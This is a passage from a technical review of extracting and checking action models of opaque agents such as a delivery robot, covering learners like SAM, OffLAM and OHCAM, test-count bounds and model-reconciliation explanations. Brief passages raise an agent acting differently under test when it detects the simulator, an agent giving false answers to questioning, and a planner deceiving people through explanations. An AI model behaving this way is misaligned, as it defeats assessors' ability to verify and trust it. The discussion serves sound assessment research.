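| Goldminer, SAM | 0.39, 0.98 | 1.00, 0.98 | 100% | 0% |
| Nomystery, OffLAM | 0.94, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Nomystery, SAM | 0.66, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.67 | 0% | 0% |

In Goldminer, OffLAM's model made perfect predictions on the test states, including what each action changes, yet every plan failed. One action makes a fact false, but this effect never appeared in the training traces, so the model left it out. The planner then relied on that fact later in its plans. SAM had not seen the effect either, but it had kept a precondition that the fact be false, as it did with the red truck.

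Stern and colleagues explain why good predictions don't guarantee good plans. The test states came from an agent that planned with the true model, but a planner with a learned model visits different states. If a mistake in the model makes a goal look easier to reach, the planner will choose plans that lead to the states where the model is wrong.

OffLAM solved every problem in 18 of the 20 domains and none in the other two. SAM solved about 80% of problems on average and never produced a failed plan, consistent with its safety guarantee. OffLAM may not be better in general, because it assumes that no action has a negative precondition. This is true of all 20 domains but may not be true of a robot that somebody else designed. The tests also had no noise, so they don't show how well NOLAM and ROSAME handle the noisy data they were built for.

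The benchmark's test problems are all solvable, so it doesn't test whether a learned model correctly yields no plan for a task the agent can't do. This gap matters to a safety assessor. SkillWrapper's tests included impossible problems, so they did check this.

An assessor can use most of these measures without a true model. Testing predictions and plans only requires somewhere to try them, so the manager could hold back some simulator runs and check how well the finished model predicts them. AMLGym's documentation now also covers learners that choose their own actions, including OLAM, but does not list the Agent Interrogation Algorithm. Recent papers on such learners also emphasise solved problems. Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* that their models were good enough to solve most problems in several numeric domains.

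### When the vocabulary or its tests are wrong

All these scores come from experiments in which the learner received the right predicates and, in most cases, error-free observations. The guarantees hold only under the same conditions.

The interrogation algorithm's theorems assume that the user's vocabulary can distinguish any two simulator states. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) call this a strong assumption in *Learning User-Interpretable Descriptions of Black-Box AI System Capabilities*. If loading depends on something the vocabulary omits, such as battery charge, no model in that vocabulary is correct, so a guarantee that the algorithm never rejects the correct model doesn't help.

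One response is to describe capabilities instead of primitive actions, but this restores the guarantee only if the agent can move between the states that look alike. QACE can treat the hidden difference between those states as chance, but the success rate it reports then depends on the mix of starting states. The assessor can at least check for the problem by repeating a query from several simulator states with the same description. If the answers differ even though the agent's actions have fixed outcomes, the vocabulary is missing a difference between the states that affects the answers.

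Even with the right predicates, a learner that eliminates candidates can discard the true one because of a single faulty test result, as we saw with SAM and as *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* points out. The interrogation algorithm, which never reconsiders a candidate it has rejected, needed 68 queries for Logistics. If each answer depended on just one test with a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error would be about 50%.

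Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce that chance to about 2% if the errors were independent. It wouldn't help with a test that is wrong in the same way every time, such as the one that places the top block of a tower "on" the bottom one.

The 2026 paper's program, OHCAM, lowers a candidate's score after a wrong prediction instead of eliminating it:

```
score = α^(number of conditions) · ε^(number of wrong predictions)
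```

Both α and ε are between 0 and 1. A smaller α favours simpler candidates, and a smaller ε penalises wrong predictions more. Suppose α is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. The robot has loaded successfully 20 times with the truck present, but the camera missed the truck once. It failed five times with the truck absent. The candidate "loading requires the truck" has one condition and one wrong prediction, so it scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The candidate "loading requires nothing" has five wrong predictions and scores 0.1^5 = 0.00001. The true candidate scores 5,000 times higher, whereas SAM would have permanently deleted the precondition.

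The drawback is that no single observation is conclusive, because a real but rare exception, such as a truck that the robot can load from a distance, looks just like a camera error.

### When an action does something the model can't express

A STRIPS entry gives an action the same effects every time, and only on the objects in the action's slots. The OHCAM paper gives the example of a robot that wipes a plate with a sponge. If the sponge is dirty, wiping makes the plate dirtier, and if a soda can is standing on the plate, wiping knocks the can off. A STRIPS entry for wipe(sponge, plate) can't express either effect. The guarantee of an equivalent model fails here because no STRIPS model is equivalent to the robot.

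Conditional-SAM, the algorithm in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, extends the safe approach to conditional effects. According to OHCAM's developers, Conditional-SAM has to reason about exponentially many possibilities, and someone must decide in advance how many additional objects an effect may involve.

OHCAM starts with the simplest possibilities for each fact: the action never changes it, always makes it true, or always makes it false. When observations contradict these, it adds one condition at a time and extends only the candidates that could still beat the best one so far. It chooses actions for which the remaining candidates' predictions differ most. In tests on six planning domains, its models solved substantially more tasks than those of other learners, even with noisy observations. It also learned two tasks on a real robot arm.

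OHCAM still assumes that each effect on an additional object has a single explanation, and that some chain of predicates connects that object to the ones in the action. The can meets the second condition because on(can, plate) connects it to the plate. OHCAM could not learn that loading a truck shakes a package off a shelf next door if no predicate linked the shelf to the truck.

### When the simulator or the answers mislead

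An error in the simulator carries over into the model, and the theorems don't rule this out because they hold only for the simulator. Learning on the real machine, as QACE and OHCAM can, avoids this problem but makes each experiment slower and each failure more serious.

Even a perfect simulator can test the wrong mix of situations. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, calculate how many tests are enough to estimate an agent's failure rate in each of m environments at once, to within ε and with a risk δ of being wrong. The number is on the order of

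```
(1 + V) · ln(m/δ) / ε²
```

V measures how poorly a single mix of tests covers all the environments. If ten depots present the robot with the same mix of situations, V is 0. If they have no situations in common, 1 + V is 10, so the robot needs about ten times as many tests. The assessor must know how often each situation occurs in each depot and be able to reproduce them all. Good results in one depot provide no guarantee for another depot with different situations.

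The agent's honesty matters more for some questions than for others. When the robot executes a plan in the simulator, the assessor observes the outcome directly. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* proposes a different kind of question, in which the agent names the preconditions that made an action fail. One such question and one successful run are enough for each action, which would reduce the 68 queries for Logistics to 12. But a false answer would be added to the model unchecked, and even an honest agent may find the question hard to answer, as with other direct questions.

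An agent can also behave differently in tests than in use, for example because the vendor supplied a newer version for testing or the agent detects the simulator. The theorems assume that the agent does not change, so in such cases they don't apply to the agent in use. An assessor can check logs of real deliveries against the model, as DAAISy does after an update, although a log rarely reveals that the agent has lost an ability.

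### What the robot's choices reveal about its beliefs

Running plans in the simulator doesn't reveal what the robot expects to happen, but an assessor can also infer a model from the robot's choices between goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that this works for any agent that is good enough at reaching a wide range of goals.

Suppose the robot's loading succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the package slips back to the ground unharmed. The assessor doesn't know the 80% and gives the robot a choice of two goals:

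- Sound the horn, then load the package 20 times and succeed *more than* r times.
- Flash the lights, then load the package 20 times and succeed *at most* r times.

Between attempts, the robot returns everything to its starting position. A robot that wants to reach either goal will choose the likelier one, and its first action reveals the choice. The assessor repeats the question with different values of r:

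| r | Chance of more than r successes | Chance of at most r successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 80% | 20% | sound the horn |
| 15 | 63% | 37% | sound the horn |
| 16 | 41% | 59% | flash the lights |
| 17 | 21% | 79% | flash the lights |

The robot switches at 16 out of 20, or 80%. The assessor needs only the robot's first action for each r, so the robot never has to load anything. The assessor can build a complete model of the probabilities by asking similar questions about every state and action.

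Real agents don't always make the best choice. Richens and colleagues therefore assume only that, for every goal with at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error of the estimate is then at most

```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

Each loading counts as two steps (making the attempt and getting the required result), and the horn or lights add one, so 20 loadings make n = 41. With P = 80% and δ = 10%, the estimate is within about nine percentage points of the true value. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point would require the robot to be competent at goals with about 3,600 steps. However, even a robot that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it satisfies the bound for long enough goals.

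The bound is less informative about rare outcomes. If a loading goes wrong in a particular way 1% of the time, the same 41-step goals guarantee only that the error is at most 2.3 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent may never have needed to learn about that outcome. Richens and colleagues also prove that no useful bound can be derived from the choices of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent can choose perfectly by knowing which action is best, without knowing how likely it is to work.

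The theorem assumes a fully observed environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and an agent that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover a robot that can break packages. The agent must also accept elaborate goals of this kind, which many delivery robots could not.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on varying amounts of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption. Even so, as the agents became competent at longer goals, the average error of the recovered model fell at about the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, but the environment is tiny, and a real robot has far more combinations of states and actions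 to ask about.

The recovered model is accurate about the environment, because an agent that chooses well must have learned how the environment works. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses the model for planning, or say what it knows in any deeper sense. To recover the agent's own beliefs, they assume that it chooses well according to its own model rather than in reality. They can then recover that model by asking the same questions.

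An assessor can't tell from the choices alone which assumption is true. If the robot switches at 18 instead of 16, it may believe that loading works 90% of the time, or it may know the true rate and choose badly. If the assessor has also measured the rate in the simulator, they can at least see that something is wrong.

### Are the models causal?

Verma and Srivastava claim in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021) that models learned by questioning are causal, while models learned from recordings are not necessarily causal. Their example of a robot that has only ever delivered blue crates illustrates the same point as the red trucks.

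They distinguish two kinds of intervention. The assessor chooses the starting state to find out which facts an action depends on, and chooses the action to find out what it changes. They take their formal definition of a cause from Joseph Halpern's work. Roughly, a fact causes an outcome if both occur, if changing the fact while holding certain others fixed would have changed the outcome, and if the explanation includes nothing unnecessary. They prove that the learned model contains all the causal relations in the agent's true model and no others.

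The basic claim is sound, but the proof relies on the learned model having exactly the same pal tuples as the true one, and the interrogation algorithm guarantees only that the two models make the same predictions. For example, the learned entry for load_truck might include the redundant condition that the package is not already in the truck, which could be superfluous by Halpern's definition. To test that condition separately, the assessor would need a state in which the package is both at the location and in the truck, and a simulator that follows the model's conventions has no such state.

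The vocabulary also limits how accurately the model can identify causes. Suppose the simulator releases the truck's brake whenever the assessor lowers the ramp, and loading requires the brake to be released. If the vocabulary has a predicate for the ramp but not for the brake, the ramp will appear in the model as the cause. The model will then wrongly predict that loading succeeds when someone lowers the ramp by hand and leaves the brake on.

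A list of effects also doesn't show how the effects are related. Loading might put the package in the truck and turn on a warning light for excess weight. An action model lists both as effects of loading but doesn't include the fact that the light depends on the weight. Richens and colleagues make a related point about the models they recover, which is that knowing how likely each next state is doesn't reveal which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. A manager can therefore rely on a correct action model to predict what follows from an action, but not to predict what would happen if someone disconnected the light's sensor.

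### What no finite set of tests can certify

Even if the vocabulary is right, the tests are reliable, the simulator is perfect and the agent never changes, the assessor still has to draw conclusions about a vast number of states from a few hundred queries. Wu and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the agent, this is impossible for rule-like capabilities, such as "the robot can load a package in every state".

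Their theorem concerns a system that either passes or fails on each of 2^n possible inputs. An assessor who can test any T inputs, choosing each one in the light of earlier results, wants to estimate the number of failures to within M. If

```
T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2)
```

and n is large enough, no method succeeds for every system with a probability of at least two thirds.

The proof uses two systems. One never fails, and the other fails on a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. Under the condition above, T tests have at most a 1/4 chance of hitting the block. If they miss it, the assessor sees only passes from either system and has to give the same estimate for both. Their failure counts differ by 2M + 1, so the estimate is off by more than M for at least one of them. If each system is equally likely, the assessor is therefore wrong at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of the time.

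Twenty true-or-false facts give 1,048,576 states. By the same calculation, about 1,300 tests cannot reliably distinguish a robot that can load in every state from one that fails in 201 of them. The faulty robot's program can be simple, since it only has to compare two numbers to decide whether a state is in the block.

Yet an assessor can identify all the preconditions of a STRIPS action with 20 facts from one success and 20 further trials. These results don't conflict, because a STRIPS action can't fail in just 201 states. If it requires even one fact to be true, it fails in the half of all states where that fact is false. Testing ten randomly chosen states would therefore have a more than 99.9% chance of revealing that the action has a precondition. Wu and colleagues give a similar example of a family of functions in which any incorrect member is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so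 a few random tests are enough to detect it.

The guarantees for STRIPS models hold only if the agent follows such a model, and black-box tests can't establish that it does. For example, a robot could follow the load_truck entry in all but 201 unusual states, and the interrogation algorithm would still return the entry unchanged.

Random tests can still support a weaker claim without any assumption about how the agent works. If the robot loads successfully in 299 randomly drawn states, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of states from the same mix. The assessor would need about 15,600 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding a failure among the 201 states. Wu and colleagues recommend stating the assumptions behind the guarantee when certifying a capability. For an extracted action model, these include the mix of states in the tests and the assumption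 that the agent fits the STRIPS form in every untested state.

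## Can an extracted model explain the agent to a person who expected something else?

When a robot does something that puzzles its manager, model reconciliation picks out the few entries in the extracted model that the manager was wrong about and that matter for the plan in question. The manager could instead read the whole model to find the reason, but that is a lot of reading for one question, and most entries will match what the manager already believed.

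Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, objected that earlier planning programs justified a plan only in terms of the program's own model. This may help an engineer who knows the program well, but not someone who pictures the robot differently. Their method starts from three things:

- the agent's model
- the person's model of the agent
- a plan that is the cheapest way to the goal in the agent's model but not in the person's.

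An explanation is a set of changes to the person's model, all taken from the agent's model, after which

```
C(π, M) = C*(M)
```

Here M is the person's model after the changes, C(π, M) is the cost of the plan π in that model (infinite if the plan doesn't work), and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The best explanation is the smallest set of changes that achieves this. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation "complete", meaning only that the person can no longer think of a lower-cost plan.

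### A constructed example: the weighing station

In a made-up example, a delivery robot is at a shelf with package p1 and has to put it into a truck at the loading bay. All actions count equally, so a plan with fewer steps is better. The robot takes four steps to drive to a weighing station, weigh the package, drive to the bay and load the package. The manager expected it to take two steps, driving straight to the bay and loading. The manager knows what the station does but thinks weighing is optional.

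The robot's model contains three entries that the manager's model lacks. The search first confirms that there is something to explain, since the robot's plan costs 4 in the manager's model and the direct plan costs 2. It then tries each change on its own:

| Entry added to the manager's model | Cheapest plan afterwards | Is the robot's plan now the cheapest? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing switches on a light at the station | 2 steps | no |
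| Unloading requires the truck's ramp to be down | 2 steps | no |
| Loading requires the package to have been weighed | 4 steps | yes |

The third change is enough, so the explanation is "loading requires the package to have been weighed". The manager doesn't need to hear about the light or the ramp.

### How the search works and how long it takes

Chakraborti and colleagues represent each model as a set of statements, such as "load has the precondition weighed". The set also covers costs, the goal and the starting state, so an explanation can correct a mistake about any of these. Each search step adds or removes one statement. The A* algorithm tries models with fewer changes first, so the first explanation it finds makes as few changes as possible. To save time, it starts with changes to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person currently expects. In the example, it would leave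 changes to unloading until last.

A planner has to find an optimal plan for every changed model, and k differences can produce 2^k changed models. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

The experimenters made these "human" models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from three benchmark domains, rather than getting them from people. With ten differences, the explanations needed two or three changes in Blocksworld and one or two in Rover. In Logistics, with five differences, they needed four or five, so they were little or no shorter than the full list.

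A faster version replaces the search for an optimal plan with simpler checks, such as whether every action contributes to a later step or the goal. In two of the four Logistics problems, it returned three changes where the exact search returned five. Five was the smallest number that made the plan optimal, so the shorter explanations must still allow a better plan.

The smallest explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm, and the smallest explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. If they later learn that driving also requires a lowered torso, but still don't know that tucking the arm lowers it, they will expect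 a separate step for that and be puzzled again by the plan.

A *monotonic* explanation avoids this because it holds no matter which of the remaining differences the person discovers. For the Fetch, the monotonic explanation is that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso. In the Rover problems, finding a monotonic explanation took 34 to 63 minutes, while finding the smallest explanation took less than two minutes.

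*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites studies with maps in which participants understood explanations of this kind and considered them necessary. It also questions whether a plan has to be optimal to be explained. Several explanations can tie for smallest, and according to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some of them more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

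### Putting an extracted model in the agent's place

In the original method, the robot explains itself, so its model is available. With a black box, the assessor has to use the extracted model instead. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes this option, in which a program acquires a full model and then reconciles it with the person's model as usual. An extracted model has the advantage of already using the person's vocabulary. But the changes to the person's model now come from the extracted model, so they are not guaranteed to be true of the robot.

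**The extracted model misses the precondition.** Suppose the assessor used a learner like FAMA on logs of successful loadings, and the learned model doesn't require packages to have been weighed. The light and the ramp are the only differences left. The direct plan still costs 2 whether the program adds one of them, both or neither, so the program finds no explanation.

At least this failure is easy to notice, because the robot's plan isn't optimal even in the extracted model, and the assessor can check this before starting the search. But the check doesn't show why. The model may lack a precondition, the robot may plan badly, or the direct road may have a cost, such as a toll, that a list of preconditions and effects leaves out.

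The robot may also mistakenly believe it has to weigh the package. In that case, even a correct model of the environment can't explain the detour, so the assessor needs a model of the robot's beliefs, as with the truck parked across town.

**The extracted model contains a spurious precondition.** Now suppose that weighing is necessary after all, and that the station also sticks a label on each package, as the manager knows. Every package that the robot loaded in the logs had been weighed and had a label, so a cautious learner like SAM keeps both as preconditions. The program now has two explanations of one change each:

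- Loading requires the package to have been weighed.
- Loading requires the package to have a label.

Either one makes the four-step plan optimal, because in the manager's model the robot can get a package weighed or labelled only at the station. The program does not favour the true one. If it picks the label, the manager is satisfied. The next day the manager prints a label in the office and sends the robot straight to the bay, where the loading fails.

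A monotonic explanation would not help, since nothing else the manager could learn from the extracted model would contradict the false explanation. Testing the model's plans would not reveal the mistake either, because every package that leaves the station has a label and the plans all work. The extra condition is harmless to a planner that always uses the station, but the manager used the explanation to do something new.

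An assessor with a simulator can test the explanation before passing it on by putting a weighed, unlabeled package at the bay and telling the robot to load it. If the robot succeeds, the label isn't a precondition. An assessor with only logs could check whether the explanation also follows from an optimistic model, which permits everything the evidence hasn't ruled out. If even that model forbids loading an unweighed package, the direct plan fails under every model that fits the logs.

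Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner free to suggest changes that aren't in its own model could deceive people. An honest assessor using an extracted model can accidentally mislead the manager in the same way.

### Learning only what the question requires

The assessor may not need a full model to answer one question. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2022, start from an alternative that the person suggests, such as "why not drive straight to the bay and load?" Their program runs the alternative in a simulator. If some action fails, the program looks for a missing precondition:

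1. It lists every fact in the vocabulary that is false in the state where the action failed.
2. It samples nearby states by taking random steps from states in either plan.
3. Whenever the action works in a sampled state, it crosses off the facts that are false there.
4. It reports a fact that is still on the list.

Step 3 makes the same inference that Stern and Juba drew from traces, but only for one action near two plans. If the list becomes empty, the program reports that the vocabulary is inadequate.

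If the alternative works but costs more, the program explains the cost instead, with statements such as "pushing the box from a pink cell costs at least 10". This figure is the lowest cost observed in sampled states where the stated facts hold, so more samples could lower it.

A fact can stay on the list by coincidence, so the program also calculates how confident it should be. A real precondition is true in every state where the action works. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that an irrelevant fact is true in those states as often as in any others, which is a share q of the time. If P is the probability so far that the fact is a precondition, one more success with the fact true raises it to

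```
P / ( P + q · (1 − P) )
```

Suppose a fact starts with a 50% probability of being a precondition for loading a package. If one package in five has been weighed, a single successful loading of a weighed package raises the probability that weighing is a precondition to 83%, and three raise it to 99%. If a fact is true in 99% of all states, even ten successful loadings in states where it is true raise the probability that it is a precondition only to 53%.

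This formula assumes that facts are independent, and the label breaks that assumption. The label is irrelevant to loading, but every package that loads has one, so the program would be as confident about the label as about the weighing. A more general version of the formula replaces q with the fact's frequency given the other facts in the state. Since the label and the weighing always occur together, neither would then gain support from the successes, which is correct. But Sreedharan and colleagues treated the facts as independent in their experiments, although they noticed that many of the concepts people had suggested were correlated.

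The method was tested on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and on variants of Sokoban. In one case, the person suggests walking left instead of jumping over a skull, and the explanation is that the agent can move left only when there is no skull on the left. The program found the right explanation every time. It had to treat the vocabulary tests as fallible, though. The tests for *Montezuma's Revenge* were 99.7% accurate on average, but strict elimination still sometimes removed the correct precondition.

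The program's confidence was above 99% for the costs in Sokoban. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, three of the four preconditions were facts that are usually true, and its confidence in those was only about 50%. It still chose correctly because it had eliminated every other concept on its list, a method that works only if the right concept is on the list. An assessor who required 90% confidence would have withheld all four *Montezuma's Revenge* explanations, even though they were correct.

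Sreedharan and colleagues also ran two studies with students. In the first, 19 out of 20 people preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition over one that only showed which action had failed and where. In the second, on costs, the main text reports that 16 out of 20 preferred the explanation in terms of concepts, but the appendix gives 14. The difference matters because, if people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time.

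In the second study, 48 people played a version of Sokoban without knowing that they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. When they broke this rule, one group read which precondition was missing, and the other saw a saliency map, which highlights the areas a trained agent would focus on. The first group finished in 44 seconds on average and the second in 134 seconds, a statistically significant difference.

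This is good evidence that naming a precondition teaches people a rule faster than highlighting part of a picture. However, the participants were learning to play the game themselves, not to predict an agent. The method also treats the person's model as empty, so it can't leave out what they already know.

### Finding out what the person believes

Reconciliation needs the person's model as well as the agent's, and Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the person's model is available. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic, because users would have to describe everything they believe about the robot. Without the person's model, a program can choose an explanation that works for several possible models, or try to find out which one is right.

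*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes how to find a single explanation that works for every candidate model of what the person knows. For example, the manager may not know that the station weighs packages. A manager who doesn't know this and is told only that loading requires weighing would see no way to load anything, so the program also has to explain that the station does the weighing. A manager who already knew hears one unnecessary statement. If the program assigns an 80% probability to the manager knowing, it could instead give the shorter explanation and accept a 20% risk that it won't be enough.

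*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) works with such probabilities. Its explanations give the person statements to add to their beliefs and existing beliefs to withdraw. The additions must make the conclusion more probable to the person, and the withdrawals must make the additions easier to believe. For example, a manager who thinks the station is only for customs parcels might not accept that every package has to go there until someone corrects that belief. The method draws all additions from the agent's knowledge and assumes that knowledge is correct, so an error in an extracted model would reach the person here too.

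In *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning* (Grover, Smith and Kambhampati, 2020), a robot questions a person. The robot starts with a model of the person in which some entries are uncertain, and n uncertain entries give 2^n candidate models. Each question gives a starting state and a goal, and the person answers with a plan or says whether one exists.

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the manager thinks that loading requires weighing, a lowered ramp, both or neither. It can ask how to get p1 from the shelf into the truck when the ramp is up. The manager's plan will include a trip to the station, lowering the ramp, both or neither, so one answer settles both entries. (The paper's own example, about the Fetch, doesn't quite work as printed. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so someone who thinks both are necessary would give the same plan as someone who thinks only of the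 arm.)

As with DAAISy's comparison of plans, this works only if the manager gives a shortest plan and doesn't add the station out of habit. The robot can instead ask about one entry at a time, in a situation where every other possible requirement is already met. For example, with the package at the bay and the ramp down, the robot can ask whether loading would work without weighing. If the manager says no, they must think weighing is required.

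In tests on four planning domains, the method needed an average of 3.7 or 3.8 questions for four uncertain entries and about 9.4 for ten, so combining entries saved few questions. About half of the questions were about whether a given plan would work. All the answers came from the benchmark planning models, so the tests did not include mistakes a person might make, such as forgetting a step or misreading a question. Verma and colleagues ask an agent for answers that include how far a plan got before it failed. Grover and colleagues thought answers of that kind could easily overwhelm a person, so they chose simple ones.

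In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) estimate a person's model from the arguments exchanged in a conversation with an AI assistant. Their program, Persona, updates the probability of each candidate model after every argument. If two of eight equally likely candidates agree with an argument that the person considers 67% likely to be true, those two then share 67% of the probability, or 33.5% each, and the other six share the remaining 33%.

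Persona also fits a curve for each person that converts their stated confidence into a probability, because people's ratings are not exact probabilities. One such curve converts a stated confidence of 60% into a probability of 67%.

In the experiment, people argued with the assistant for up to five rounds about whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. After each round they ranked four views about the venue. The researchers analysed data from 184 participants. In rounds two to four, Persona predicted the rankings significantly better than a version that used the same curve for everyone, but in round five the difference was not significant. Persona was no better than a plain update without a curve at estimating how strongly people believed particular arguments.

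The participants chose their counterarguments from a list, so the program never had to translate ordinary speech into logic. Tang and colleagues leave that translation, and the use of these models in planning, to future work. The 2026 paper on assistive robots uses a language model to predict, from the user's question, where the user's understanding differs from the robot's, rather than building a full model of the person.

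**When the person is right.** *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account of reconciliation in which the user can also correct the agent's model. This matters even more with an extracted model, since the manager may have watched the robot load a package that nobody had weighed. The manager's two-step plan works in one model and fails in the other, so it can serve as a distinguishing query. The assessor can run it in the simulator before deciding whose model to change.

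### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

No published experiment appears to question an opaque agent, reconcile the extracted model with what a particular person expected, and measure whether that person then predicts the agent better. Verma and colleagues' user study tested whether people could use descriptions of capabilities, not whether an explanation could correct a mistaken expectation. *Bridging the Gap* comes closest, since it goes from a simulator to real users, but it doesn't model what those users believed. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) discusses reconciliation for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, but it uses saliency maps for explanations and reports no experiments.

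A useful test would ask people to predict what the agent will do in new situations, before and after they receive an explanation. Asking whether they found the explanation convincing would not be enough, since the false one about the label would pass. Some of the new situations, such as a package that has a label but has never been on the scales, should therefore distinguish the stated reason from its likely alternatives. Experimenters who built the agent themselves could also give a second group explanations from its true model. If that group predicted well and the group with the extracted model did not, the extraction would be at fault. If both groups predicted badly, the experimenters would have to examine their model of the person or the form of the explanation.
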